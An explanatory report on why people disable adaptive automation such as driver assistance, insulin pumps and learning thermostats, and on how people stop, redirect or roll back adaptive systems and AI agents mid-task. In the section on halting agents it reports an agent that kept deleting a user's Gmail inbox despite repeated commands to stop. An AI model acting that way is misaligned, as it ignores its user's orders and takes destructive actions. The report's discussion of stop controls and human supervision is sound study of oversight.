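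The students tended to want the fuller explanation for missions they found harder. In the first experiment, they rated each mission's difficulty from 1 to 10 before choosing. Missions for which they wanted the fuller explanation averaged 5.5, and the others averaged 3.9. In the second experiment, 63% of those who had used the fuller version said they chose it based on difficulty. People evidently have some sense of when a task is hard for them.

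Students paid less attention to what was at stake. The first experiment labelled some missions high-risk, and a mistake on these reduced the student's bonus by more. Students chose the fuller explanation on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, which was not a significant difference.

Users can also sense that a task is difficult without knowing when help will be useful. The fuller explanation was potentially most valuable when the software had made a mistake, which can happen on an easy mission. Students in the first experiment had to choose before they saw the advice, so they had no chance to become suspicious of it. Students in the second could see the advice first, but having a choice still didn't help them catch more errors.

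Tatasciore and colleagues hesitate, with good reason, to conclude that students asked for the fuller explanation too rarely. Declining help is disuse only if the help would have improved the result. In these experiments, the fuller explanation did not reliably improve sensitivity even when everyone had to see it, so people who skipped it may have lost very little.

However, when the researchers combined these results with those of four of their earlier experiments, the fuller explanation did improve sensitivity, speed up decisions and reduce workload. Sensitivity improved because people accepted more correct advice, not because they rejected more wrong advice. In the second experiment, the benefit appeared in the last of the three blocks, once people had practised. A beginner who tries the fuller version a few times and finds it useless may therefore give up before it starts to help.

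Always showing the fuller version would reach the students who never asked for it, about a sixth of the first group and a quarter of the second, but it would also make everyone process information they often don't need. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest testing software that uses a person's past results to estimate how difficult each mission is for them, then displays the estimate. The person would then decide whether to ask for more information. This divides the work sensibly, because the software can track thousands of past decisions and the person knows what they are trying to do now.

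## Why people switch off adaptation that would help them

A feature that helps people on average may not be worth having for a particular person. Students who skipped the fuller explanation may have lost little, and the same may be true of a driver who turns off lane warnings or a family that keeps overruling its thermostat.

### When help is worth having

Suppose a car gives its driver 100 lane warnings. Four catch a real drift, and the driver values each of these at 20 points. The other 96 come when the driver is moving over on purpose or the camera has misread the road, and each subtracts 1 point for annoyance. The total is 80 − 96 = −16, so the driver is better off without the warnings. If the manufacturer cuts the unneeded warnings to 40 and keeps the four useful ones, the total becomes 80 − 40 = +40, and switching the warnings off would be disuse.

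Let *U* be the number of useful warnings, each with benefit *b*, and *F* the number of unneeded ones, each with burden *c*. The warnings are worth having if *Ub* > *Fc*, which means *F*/*U* < *b*/*c*. For this driver, *b*/*c* is 20. The first version gave 24 unneeded warnings for each useful one and the second gave 10, so the right choice changed from off to on without any change in the driver's attitude to safety.

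The 20 points cover only a useful warning's value to the driver, but a drifting car can also hit a cyclist. If each useful warning is worth another 10 points to other people, the first version has a total value of 120 − 96 = +24, even though it is still worth −16 to the driver. Thatcham Research assesses cars for British insurers. Its employee Yousif Al-Ani told Passingham, in the article *Is technology ruining new cars?* for the consumer organisation Which?, that the company looks for the safest car to insure, not the one with the fewest false interventions. He added that these goals often conflict.

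Help that benefits most people can make some people worse off. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 customer service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. For four weeks, 2,895 of them had an AI tool that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. These agents could send a suggestion unchanged, edit it or ignore it, and 17.9% of them never used the tool.

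Using the tool raised customers' ratings by an average of 0.18 points on a five-point scale. But among the fifth of agents with the best earlier ratings, using it lowered ratings, and more customers came back with the same problem. When these agents used the tool, they spent longer in other chats while the customer waited. Agents with higher earlier ratings also tended to use the tool less. For many of the best agents, that was probably the right decision, though a manager who saw only the average benefit would call it disuse.

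### False alarms

Unneeded warnings usually outnumber useful ones because real danger is rare. Suppose one lane crossing in 500 is dangerous. A system that catches every dangerous crossing and wrongly warns about only 5% of the others gives about 25 unneeded warnings for each useful one, which is more than the driver in the example would accept.

Some of these warnings are technically correct. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, explain that lane warnings sound much more often in normal driving than warnings of a collision ahead, partly because many people change lanes without indicating. The system correctly detects that the car has left its lane, but the driver already knows that. A test of sensor accuracy would count such a warning as a success even though the driver would find it a nuisance.

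Accuracy figures can also hide the errors that drivers notice. Speed assistance works out the speed limit from road signs and map data, and warns drivers who exceed it. According to Carwow's *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don’t trust them*, official tests measure how accurate the system is over the distance travelled, whereas Thatcham checked it at each point where the limit changed. On a 100-kilometre drive with 20 changes of limit, a system that got ten of them wrong and corrected itself after 500 metres each time would be right for 95% of the distance but wrong at half of the changes. Thatcham's tests, also reported in Awan's *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (2026), suggest that a system can pass its official assessment and still lose drivers' confidence.

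### Trust and self-confidence

People also weigh their trust in the system against their trust in themselves. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1994), John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated juice pasteurisation plant in which they could control the pumps by hand or leave them to the automation. Operators tended to choose whichever they trusted more, the automation or their own control. They also tended to stay with the method they were already using.

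People may turn off a system they consider reliable because they consider themselves more reliable. The reasons drivers gave in a British survey reported by Which? fit this account. Most people who had disabled speed assistance felt they didn't need it. Of those who had turned off lane-keeping assistance, which steers the car back towards its lane, half found it dangerous, annoying or distracting. Fewer errors might persuade the second group to turn it back on, but would do little to persuade drivers who are confident they already know the speed limit.

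Self-confidence can lead people to reject good advice as well as bad. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or younger in nine countries. Each person identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst in most rounds, and could then change their answer. The table covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could check the answer themselves.

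| Response to the AI's advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how well people had done in practice. The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate. Kahn and colleagues conclude that reducing over-reliance does not automatically reduce aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement.

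The figures for rejected advice are much less reliable than those for wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues say they analysed only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 702 people with five easier rounds each, about 45% of them with AI advice, would give roughly 1,580 advised rounds in total, and the analysis contains 1,592. The cadets' totals also nearly match (about 519 expected and 516 analysed). The researchers therefore seem to have included people who already agreed with correct advice, and counted their unchanged answers as rejections. If so, the true rates could be much lower and could differ between the groups.

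The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so the study cannot show that military training caused the difference between them. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that someone who kept their first answer may have been confident in it, without distrusting the AI.

### One visible error

A system's mistakes are easier to notice than its successes. A driver may feel only a slight tug at the wheel when lane-keeping prevents a crash, but will remember it pulling the car towards an obstacle.

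Passingham describes Eileen, a 75-year-old driver whose car once gave the limit in a 30 mph zone as 80. It also corrected her steering when she crossed the centre line to pass parked cars. The sudden turn of the wheel terrified her, and she considered buying an older car without the technology. Passingham notes that one incident can destroy a driver's faith in these systems.

In the experiments reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let participants rely on either an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. People who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

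This reaction is sometimes rational. Software will often repeat an error, whereas a human who misreads a sign today may read it correctly tomorrow. Passingham describes cars that read unofficial 5 mph signs as 50, or a three-tonne weight limit ("3 t") as a speed limit of 30. Someone who passes such a sign every day is right to expect another error there, but wrong to assume that the system is equally bad on every other road.

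### Why a switch stays off

People keep learning how good a system is only while they leave it on, so someone who turns it off may never revise a low opinion that was based on bad luck.

Suppose an adaptive behaviour has an 80% chance of a good week. The user gains 3 points in a good week and loses 4 in a bad one, for an average gain of 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 points a week, so the behaviour is worth having. But if people turn it off after their first bad week and never turn it back on, the share who still have it on after *n* weeks is 0.8*ⁿ*, which is only 11% after ten weeks.

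A feature that someone has switched off also stays off when the system improves. The consumer group Which? received hundreds of complaints after asking drivers about lane-keeping assistance in the MG4, and the manufacturer later released a software update. A driver who had permanently turned the feature off would not have noticed any improvement. Similarly, someone who turned off ChatGPT's memory in 2024 was judging a system that OpenAI has since replaced.

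The Day's *Drivers often turn off lane departure systems out of irritation* (2017) describes two studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In the first, only a third of 184 Hondas had their lane system on, but all except one had the forward collision warning on, which suggests that these drivers were not rejecting safety technology in general. In the second, the lane systems kept their setting from the previous trip, so a driver who pressed the button once in irritation would still have no lane warnings the next day.

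### What drivers switch off

Recent surveys give different figures for how many people turn off driver assistance. Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech* (2026) and Collision Repair Mag's *Safety Switch* both put the share at one in five, the latter citing a survey of more than 500 drivers by Monash University in Australia. Passingham reports that just over half of the British owners with such features turned at least one of them off at least some of the time. That wording would include a driver who silenced the speed warning once during roadworks, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

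Surveys with a separate question for each function are more useful. The table shows the share of drivers who said they turned each function off, with the newest survey first. The British column again includes drivers who only sometimes turned the function off.

| Function | German truck drivers, 2026 | European motoring club members, 2026 | UK car owners, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping | 56% | About a third | 42% |
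| Speed assistance | 16% | Not given | 46% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 15% | 12.8% | Not given |
| Automatic emergency braking | 5% | Not given | 34% |

The truck figures come from *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026), published by ETSC, a European road safety organisation. Drivers were 11 times as likely to turn off lane-keeping as emergency braking. Annoyance explains that difference better than poor training, which should affect every function. Just over half of the drivers found the frequent warnings, errors and interventions distracting or annoying, although most considered the systems useful. ETSC instead attributes the problem to a lack of training, because 32% of the drivers had received no briefing on the technology.

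The figures for motoring club members come from FIA Region I's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2026), a survey of more than 13,500 people. It found that 69% often or always used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. FIA reports that nearly a third did not use lane-keeping, in addition to the third who turned it off.

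People can lose more useful help when a single switch controls several functions. Passingham notes that in many cars, drivers cannot turn off routine lane-keeping without also turning off the emergency version, which should act only when the car is about to cross a solid line. A driver who turns off lane-keeping to avoid small steering corrections therefore loses the intervention most likely to prevent a serious crash.

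### Lane systems that more drivers left on

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) checks the settings in people's cars instead of relying on what drivers remember and admit in surveys. Between August and October 2023, observers working for Cox and colleagues recorded the settings of 2,384 cars that owners had brought to ten dealerships near Washington, DC. Lane systems were on in 87% of them. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) had reported that lane systems were off nearly half the time.

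The increase is partly due to which cars the observers saw, because about two-thirds were Mazdas and Volvos, whose owners tend to leave the systems on. But among the four manufacturers in both studies, use of lane systems that steer either rose or stayed high. Cox and colleagues link the improvement to three design changes:

- Steering: almost all the newer cars could correct the steering as well as warn the driver. Their lane systems were 54% more likely to be on than those that only warned.
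- Vibration: most manufacturers had replaced beeps with a vibrating steering wheel. Those that still relied on sound had the highest shares of systems turned off.
- Menus: systems that drivers controlled through a menu were 15% more likely to be on than those with a button.

In IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), Cox describes the new designs as "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying". Vibration makes each unneeded warning less annoying, so more drivers have a good reason to keep the system. Having to use a menu makes people less likely to turn it off whether or not it is worth having. This may prevent a hasty decision after one irritating trip, but it may also keep the system on for a driver whose total is still −16. The share of systems left on does not distinguish between these cases.

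Default settings also make it harder to count how many people switched a feature off. Among cars with speed warnings, 70% had the visual warning on, but only 14% of those that offered an audible warning had it on. The low figure for sound isn't clear evidence that drivers rejected it. The manual for one Mazda model says it leaves the factory with the warnings off, and only 2% of the Mazdas had the sound on, so many of those drivers had probably never tried it. In a separate survey that Cox and colleagues cite, more than 60% of drivers said they would be open to keeping an audible warning on.

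### Popular help and useful help

Switching off a function is disuse only if the function would have helped. The University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives* reports that lane-keeping assistance reduced crashes by 19.1%, more than any other function compared, yet nearly 45% of drivers had turned it off. Some studies linked adaptive cruise control to 8% more crashes, possibly because drivers relied on it too much or paid less attention. Drivers may therefore be turning off the more protective function and keeping one that sometimes encourages misuse.

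Drivers can feel the comfort of adaptive cruise control on every trip, but most will never know whether lane-keeping has saved them from a crash. Whether they leave a function on or switch it off is therefore better evidence of how pleasant it is than of how much it protects them.

When drivers switch a function off, it also looks less effective in crash statistics that cover all equipped cars. If the function is on in a share *s* of those cars and their crashes fall by *R* overall, the reduction in cars with it on is roughly *R*/*s*. IIHS reports that cars with lane departure warning had 11% fewer relevant crashes. If half of those cars had the warning on, the reduction for drivers who used it would be about 22%. This assumes that drivers who leave it on are otherwise similar to those who don't, but they may be more careful. Still, a regulator who sees the 11% could underestimate how much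 the warning helps people who use it.

### Insulin pumps and thermostats

Some insulin pumps have an automatic mode that measures glucose and adjusts the background dose, although the user still has to enter meals. *Real world hybrid closed-loop discontinuation* (Laurel Messer and colleagues, 2020) reports on 92 young people who started using one such pump. Within six months, 28 of them (30%) had stopped using the automatic mode, most after the third month. Their main complaints were difficulty calibrating the sensor, the number of alarms, and the time it took to keep the system working.

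People whose blood glucose was higher at the start were more likely to stop using the mode. This may not be a clear case of disuse, even though they seemingly had the most to gain. The mode helps only if the user keeps up with the calibrations, and someone who already finds diabetes care hard to manage may get more alarms and less benefit. A sensor that needs less calibration would help these users more than advice to keep trying.

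The best-known study of learning thermostats is Rayoung Yang and Mark Newman's *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013). They interviewed 23 users of the Nest, which learns a heating schedule from the user's adjustments and senses whether anyone is home. Ten of the users also kept a diary for three weeks. People liked the Nest overall but found its intelligent features less useful than they had expected, and some developed workarounds. In *Breaching the Future* (2019), Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues cite the study as evidence that users often had trouble understanding what the thermostat was doing.

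The Nest could not detect why someone had changed the temperature. If a person with a fever turns up the heating for one evening, the thermostat may treat this as a new preference and heat the house the next evening too, so the person has to override it again. In a learning system, an override can also update the user model, so a correction may cause the next mistake. Yang and Newman suggested letting people mark an event as an exception, so that the thermostat would not learn from a change meant for one evening.

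The study was based on interviews and diaries, so it is better evidence of why people overruled their thermostats than of how often they did. It also describes an early version of the product. Nilsson and colleagues later showed 32 people scenarios of automated homes, including one in which the windows opened without explanation. The researchers concluded that people expect to understand and control such systems, but the participants had not lived with the technology.

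### Letting people change the result

If people reject imperfect help because they can't change it, allowing small changes may persuade them to keep it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants predicted students' scores on a standardised test, with extra pay for accuracy. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model. The researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

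About a third of people chose to use the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a second experiment, about 70% of those who could adjust the forecasts chose the model, whether the limit was 10, 5 or only 2 percentiles, compared with just under half of those who could not change them. People who could make adjustments also got more accurate results overall, because more of them used the model.

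People wanted some influence on the result, but a small adjustment was enough, and its size mattered surprisingly little. This suggests that a simple "a bit less" control might keep many people from disabling the imagined assistant's softened tone altogether.

Later experiments mostly support the finding but show that the kind of control matters. In *Comparing Different Kinds of Influence on an Algorithm in Its Forecasting Process* (2022), Zulia Gubaydullina and colleagues confirmed that people used an algorithm more when they could adjust its output, but letting them influence its input had only a limited effect. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* (2023), Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova mostly confirmed the benefit of adjusting the output, though they had some difficulty reproducing the earlier results. They also found that letting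 people choose which algorithm to train helped, while letting them change its inputs did not. Offering control over both the process and the outcome was no better than offering only one.

These results suggest that controls work better when they act on what people can see. Editing an assistant's memory changes an input, and users may find it hard to tell what effect an edit has had. A slider that immediately shortens the answer on the screen is closer to the control that worked. But people in the experiments chose only once between two forecasting methods. The results do not show that someone annoyed by an adaptive behaviour every day would keep it for months because it had a slider.

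In the Alibaba experiment, agents could edit every suggestion, but more than a sixth of them never used one. When agents did use suggestions, they sent them unchanged about three times as often as they edited them. Every agent with the tool could edit, so the experiment cannot show whether more would have refused a tool without that option.

### Snooze, reduce or ask again

A plain off switch protects people from unwanted help, but it works the same way whether they want the help gone for now or for good. A snooze turns the behaviour off for a set time, then turns it back on. The table shows how much difference this can make in the earlier example, where an adaptive behaviour was worth an average of 1.6 points a week. It gives the average total over a year, starting with the behaviour on.

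| What the user does after each bad week | Points in a year |
|---|---|
| Turns it off for good | 8 |
| Snoozes it for four weeks | 47 |
| Snoozes it for one week | 70 |
| Leaves it on | 83 |

A snooze recovers most of the lost value here because the behaviour is worth having. Someone who loses a point every week it is on would lose 11 points over the year by repeatedly snoozing it for four weeks, but only 1 by turning it off after the first week. Systems should therefore offer a snooze alongside the off switch, not in place of it. Rules that require some car functions to turn back on at each start effectively impose a snooze that lasts one trip.

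Mazda's cars provided something close to a field test of temporary and lasting off buttons. In some cars, a button turned off several assistance functions for the current trip, while the lasting setting was in a menu. In others, the button turned the lane system off until the driver pressed it again. Cox and colleagues found almost every lane system on in both groups (100% of 254 cars and 99% of 452), so neither design could have raised the rate much. The observers also could not tell how often drivers used the temporary button on the road.

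Reducing a behaviour is better than switching it off when it is useful but too frequent or too intrusive. Among cars that could correct the steering, 11% had only the warning on. Without this middle setting, some of these drivers might have turned off the whole system. A speed warning can be reduced by having it sound only when the driver is further over the limit. In the survey that Cox and colleagues cite, 80% of drivers said they would accept a sound at 10 mph over the limit, but only 30% would accept one at 1 or 2 mph over.

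A higher threshold also reduces protection somewhat. If the warning sounds only at 10 mph over the limit, a driver on a 25 mph residential street hears nothing until 35 mph, where a collision is much more likely to kill a pedestrian. Cox and colleagues suggest a percentage instead. A warning at 11% over the limit would sound at about 28 mph on that street but allow roughly 8 mph of leeway on many motorways. This keeps the warnings people are most likely to need and removes many they would find petty.

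The last option is to leave the behaviour off and ask later whether the person wants to try it again. As with asking before a change, the expected benefit has to outweigh the interruption. If there is a one in ten chance that someone now wants a feature worth 40 points, the expected benefit is 4 points, which justifies a question whose interruption subtracts 1 point. Each refusal lowers that chance, so if a system keeps asking on a fixed schedule, the interruptions will soon outweigh the expected benefit.

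A good time to ask users whether to turn an adaptation back on is when something relevant has changed. After a software update, a car could tell the driver that its lane-keeping now makes fewer corrections on narrow roads, and offer a trial for one trip. An assistant could ask about reminders after the user has missed an appointment, though it would have to know about the appointment. Someone who turned the behaviour off for privacy should be able to refuse these questions permanently, because the assistant would have to keep monitoring them to know when to ask.

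## Stopping an adaptive system in the middle of a task

It is harder to stop an adaptive system while it is steering a car, pushing down an aircraft's nose or spending money than to turn off lane warnings in a menu, because people have less time to think. A promise that people can stop a system "at any time" usually means only that the switch always responds. For the switch to help, people also have to notice that they need it, know what the system is doing, have time to act, and be able to carry on without the system.

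The switch helps only if all four conditions hold. If someone has a 90% chance of meeting each condition after meeting the ones before it, the switch helps in only about 66% of cases (0.9⁴), even if it works every time they press it.

### Noticing the need to stop

People who only supervise a task tend to lose some situation awareness, their knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an "automation conundrum" in which supervisors become less likely to notice critical information and intervene effectively as automation becomes more reliable.

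A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the designs in each experiment from least to most automated and checked whether the results followed the same order. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is +1 if more automation always goes with a higher score, −1 if always with a lower one, and 0 if there is no consistent pattern.

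| Outcome | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance when it failed and people took over | −0.34 |
| Workload | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

More automation improved routine performance but made recovery worse when the automation failed. The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose what to do. The correlation (tau) was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. However, at most four of the six experiments measured recovery, and the method considers only whether a difference was significant, not how large it was.

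More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. Their objection is a good reason not to expect the same figures in a real cockpit, but it does not show that pilots there recover well.

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested how well 204 students took over from automation in simulated air traffic control. Each student faced 30 conflicts, which were pairs of aircraft that would come too close unless one changed altitude. For half the students, the automation highlighted pairs on converging paths and the student decided whether to act. For the other half, it resolved the conflicts itself. Both versions missed the same six conflicts, which the students had to find and resolve by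 hand.

Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, although the share they resolved did not differ significantly. Everyone had practised for 30 minutes without automation, and the researchers assigned the versions at random, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the delay. Students who had been judging highlighted pairs were probably already following the traffic more closely, but they also raised more false alarms.

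Every three minutes, the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. When workload was one point above a student's own average, the odds of resolving the next missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. A student who would normally resolve 80% of them would then resolve about 70%. A one-point rise in fatigue reduced the odds by a factor of 1.40, while a one-point rise in trust increased them by a factor of 1.36.

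The result for trust is surprising, because one might expect people who trust automation more to watch it less. An earlier experiment by the same group found that rising trust slowed recovery and that workload made no difference, but Griffiths and colleagues could not reproduce either finding. It would therefore be premature to build a system that changes its level of automation in response to ratings of trust or workload.

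### Knowing the current mode

A mode is a state that determines what a system will do next or what its controls will do. Mode awareness means knowing which mode is active and what would change it. This is harder with an adaptive system because it can change mode without anyone touching a control. If the imagined assistant starts shortening its answers and the user doesn't realise, they have no reason to stop it.

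An "on" light is only a partial solution. In the air traffic experiment, the screen showed whether conflict detection was active. This label did not change when the automation missed a conflict, and it was still accurate because the software was running. The software could not have reported a miss it had not detected. A list of the aircraft pairs it had checked might have helped more, because students could have compared it with the map.

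Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, recommend making changes from the normal state stand out. In complex and uncertain situations, they also prefer information that stays on screen to information that pops up. Their evidence is a literature review and feedback from 21 practitioners, not a test of how quickly people notice a change of mode.

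### Having enough time

Stopping an adaptive system prevents harm only if someone can notice the problem, understand it, and then stop the system and take over before the harm occurs. Moving the switch closer to the person's hand reduces only the time needed to stop the system and take over, which is often the shortest of the three steps.

How much a delay matters depends on *T*. Someone who dislikes a softened tone can wait until next week to turn it off. One aircraft in the air traffic simulation flew at 510 knots, and at that speed it would travel 1.7 nautical miles during a 12.1-second delay, about a third of the minimum horizontal separation of five nautical miles. Adjusting the automation also gives busy people more work, and the students' ratings suggest that they are then more likely to miss the problem.

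### Doing the task without help

A person who stops the system in time still has to finish the task. For *AdaptiveCoPilot*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 pilots who had tried a prototype that guides them through preflight helicopter checks. Sensors on the forehead estimate the pilot's mental workload, and a language model adjusts the amount of text, speech and visual cues.

Several pilots liked the timing of the guidance but wanted the system to defer to the pilot's judgement and wanted to keep the paper checklist. "If the plane fails, the paper checklist is still there," one said. The same pilot worried that people used to guidance would react more slowly and might "panic" if it failed or arrived late. Two experienced Black Hawk helicopter pilots thought the system was useful for training but unnecessary for experts on routine flights.

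Wen and colleagues also tested the prototype with eight pilots in a virtual cockpit. The pilots made about 36% fewer errors with the checklist and a simple error alarm than with adaptive guidance. The researchers suspect that pilots became complacent with the guidance. The guidance saved no significant time, although the paper's abstract reports faster completion. The researchers did not switch the guidance off partway through a task, so the pilot's prediction of panic remains untested.

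### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how people can have an off switch and still be unable to use it effectively. The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It operated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. It relied on one sensor at a time. Pilots could stop it with two cut-out switches that disconnected the tail's electric motor.

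Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. According to the 2019 final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered it more than 20 times with the electric trim switches on the control column, but neither pilot used the cut-out. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals or training, which the investigators listed as a contributing factor.

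The crew could not tell what was starting and stopping the movement. At one point they extended the flaps, which stopped MCAS, but it resumed when they retracted them. Pilots who knew what triggered it could have left the flaps extended while they dealt with the problem.

A different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. They used the cut-out, adjusted the tail by hand and landed safely. Pilots could therefore find the right switch without knowing about MCAS, but the next crew was not guaranteed to find it. The first crew did not record in the aircraft's log that they had used the cut-out, so the accident crew could not learn from it.

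Pilots also had little time to respond. In 2020, the Transportation Committee of the US House of Representatives reported that federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds, whereas a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten in a simulator. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the tail movement in a simulator, but without the sensor failure that could cause it. In the accidents, that failure also shook the control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude.

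Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. By then Boeing had told airlines about the hazard, and the crew used the cut-out. But the cut-out also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim, leaving them with a hand-operated wheel that they could not turn effectively at the aircraft's high speed. Flight data show the electric trim working again shortly before the crash, which implies that someone had reconnected it, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

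Ethiopia's accident investigators blamed MCAS in their 2022 final report. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, and that the report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. Even if the NTSB is right, pressing the switch was only one part of the recovery. The pilots also had to control their speed to keep the manual alternative usable.

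### Halting, finishing and rolling back an agent's work

An AI agent is a program that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task in several steps. Suppose one is booking a trip. It has paid €300 for a flight and has not yet booked a hotel when the user presses stop. The command could mean any of these:

- Halt at once: the agent does nothing more. The user has a flight but no hotel.
- Finish the current step: the agent completes the action already under way, then stops. If it is only comparing hotels, it finishes the comparison without booking one.
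- Roll back: the agent cancels the flight and tries to recover the money.

Stopping the agent during the payment is harder. If it halts before the airline replies, it may not know whether the payment went through, and restarting the task could result in a second charge. Waiting for the reply is safer. But if an agent is deleting the wrong files, each action does more damage, so it should halt at once.

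*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, a prototype that pauses an agent between steps. If the user changes the task during the pause, TaskVM discards any action the agent was still preparing under the old instructions. It cannot recall an action already sent to another application.

A stop control should not depend on the agent's cooperation. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes an agent built with the OpenClaw software that began deleting a Gmail inbox and continued despite repeated commands to stop. An agent has to interpret a message typed into a chat, as it does any other input, and it may not stop. A control that blocks the agent's access to tools prevents it from using them even if it ignores the message.

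Rolling back is usually the hardest of the three. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends the saga pattern, which pairs each step with one that compensates for it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". Some actions have no compensating step, so the design requires explicit authorisation before an agent takes them.

Compensating for an action does not always restore what existed before. If an airline refunds €180 of a €300 flight, the user has still lost €120. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. The system must have a full record of the earlier state, the user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. The flight purchase does not meet the last two, because the airline has received the money and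 has to agree to return it.

Restoring a copy of a shared file saved before an agent's edit can also erase changes that someone else made after the edit, as Waghmare and Sufi found in tests. Merging the versions preserved those changes when they were in a separate paragraph, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits.

The researchers also classified 536 tools that agents can use and put 115 of them in the least reversible class. These labels are still drafts. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, only 75 matched the reviewer's ratings.

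Undoing the trip may also involve several kinds of record. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, distinguishes between undoing a stored fact, undoing a partly completed task and undoing an effect on the outside world. Deleting "the user is going to Lisbon" from memory doesn't cancel the flight, and pausing memory doesn't stop a booking. The survey calls rollback "the rarest capability" among the systems it covers.

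People may feel more in control without becoming better at intervening. Yang and colleagues had 37 people supervise recorded agent runs through TaskVM and a chat window. Participants rated their ability to stop and redirect the agent at 5.68 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.43 with chat, but the researchers scored 12 of 35 interventions as successful with each interface. The median time to intervene was 85 seconds with TaskVM and 66 with chat, but the difference was not statistically significant.

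Yang and colleagues treat the equal success rates as a check that neither interface had easier tasks. But by the end of the trials, 18 people had succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with chat, one with neither and nobody with both. That split would be extremely unlikely if success with one interface were unrelated to success with the other, so the task assignments or the scoring may have affected it.

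Users often want to redirect an agent instead of stopping it for good. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted six models partway through 165 web tasks with a new or corrected instruction. When the interruption added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5 (since replaced by newer models), completed about 55% of the tasks, and the weakest completed about 23%. The comparison runs did not include the added requirement, so the results do not show how many of the failures the interruption caused.

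### How well people supervise agents

Supervising an agent closely takes much of the time the agent was supposed to save. In a survey of software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, and 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. The figures add up to more than 100%, so some people do both. One practitioner said that following every step made them feel like a "maintainer of AI" instead of someone who benefited from it.

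*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers stepped in mainly when an agent departed from the purpose, scope or direction of the task, and wanted it to pause at similar points. For the travel agent, that means asking before it books a flight on a different day, but not before every search. The survey recorded developers' preferences and did not test whether such pauses would catch more mistakes.

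Supervision can help even when people don't see everything. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites with manipulative designs. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs while supervising, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they concentrated on the agent's path and paid less attention to the rest of the page. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and often missing actions because the screen changed too quickly.

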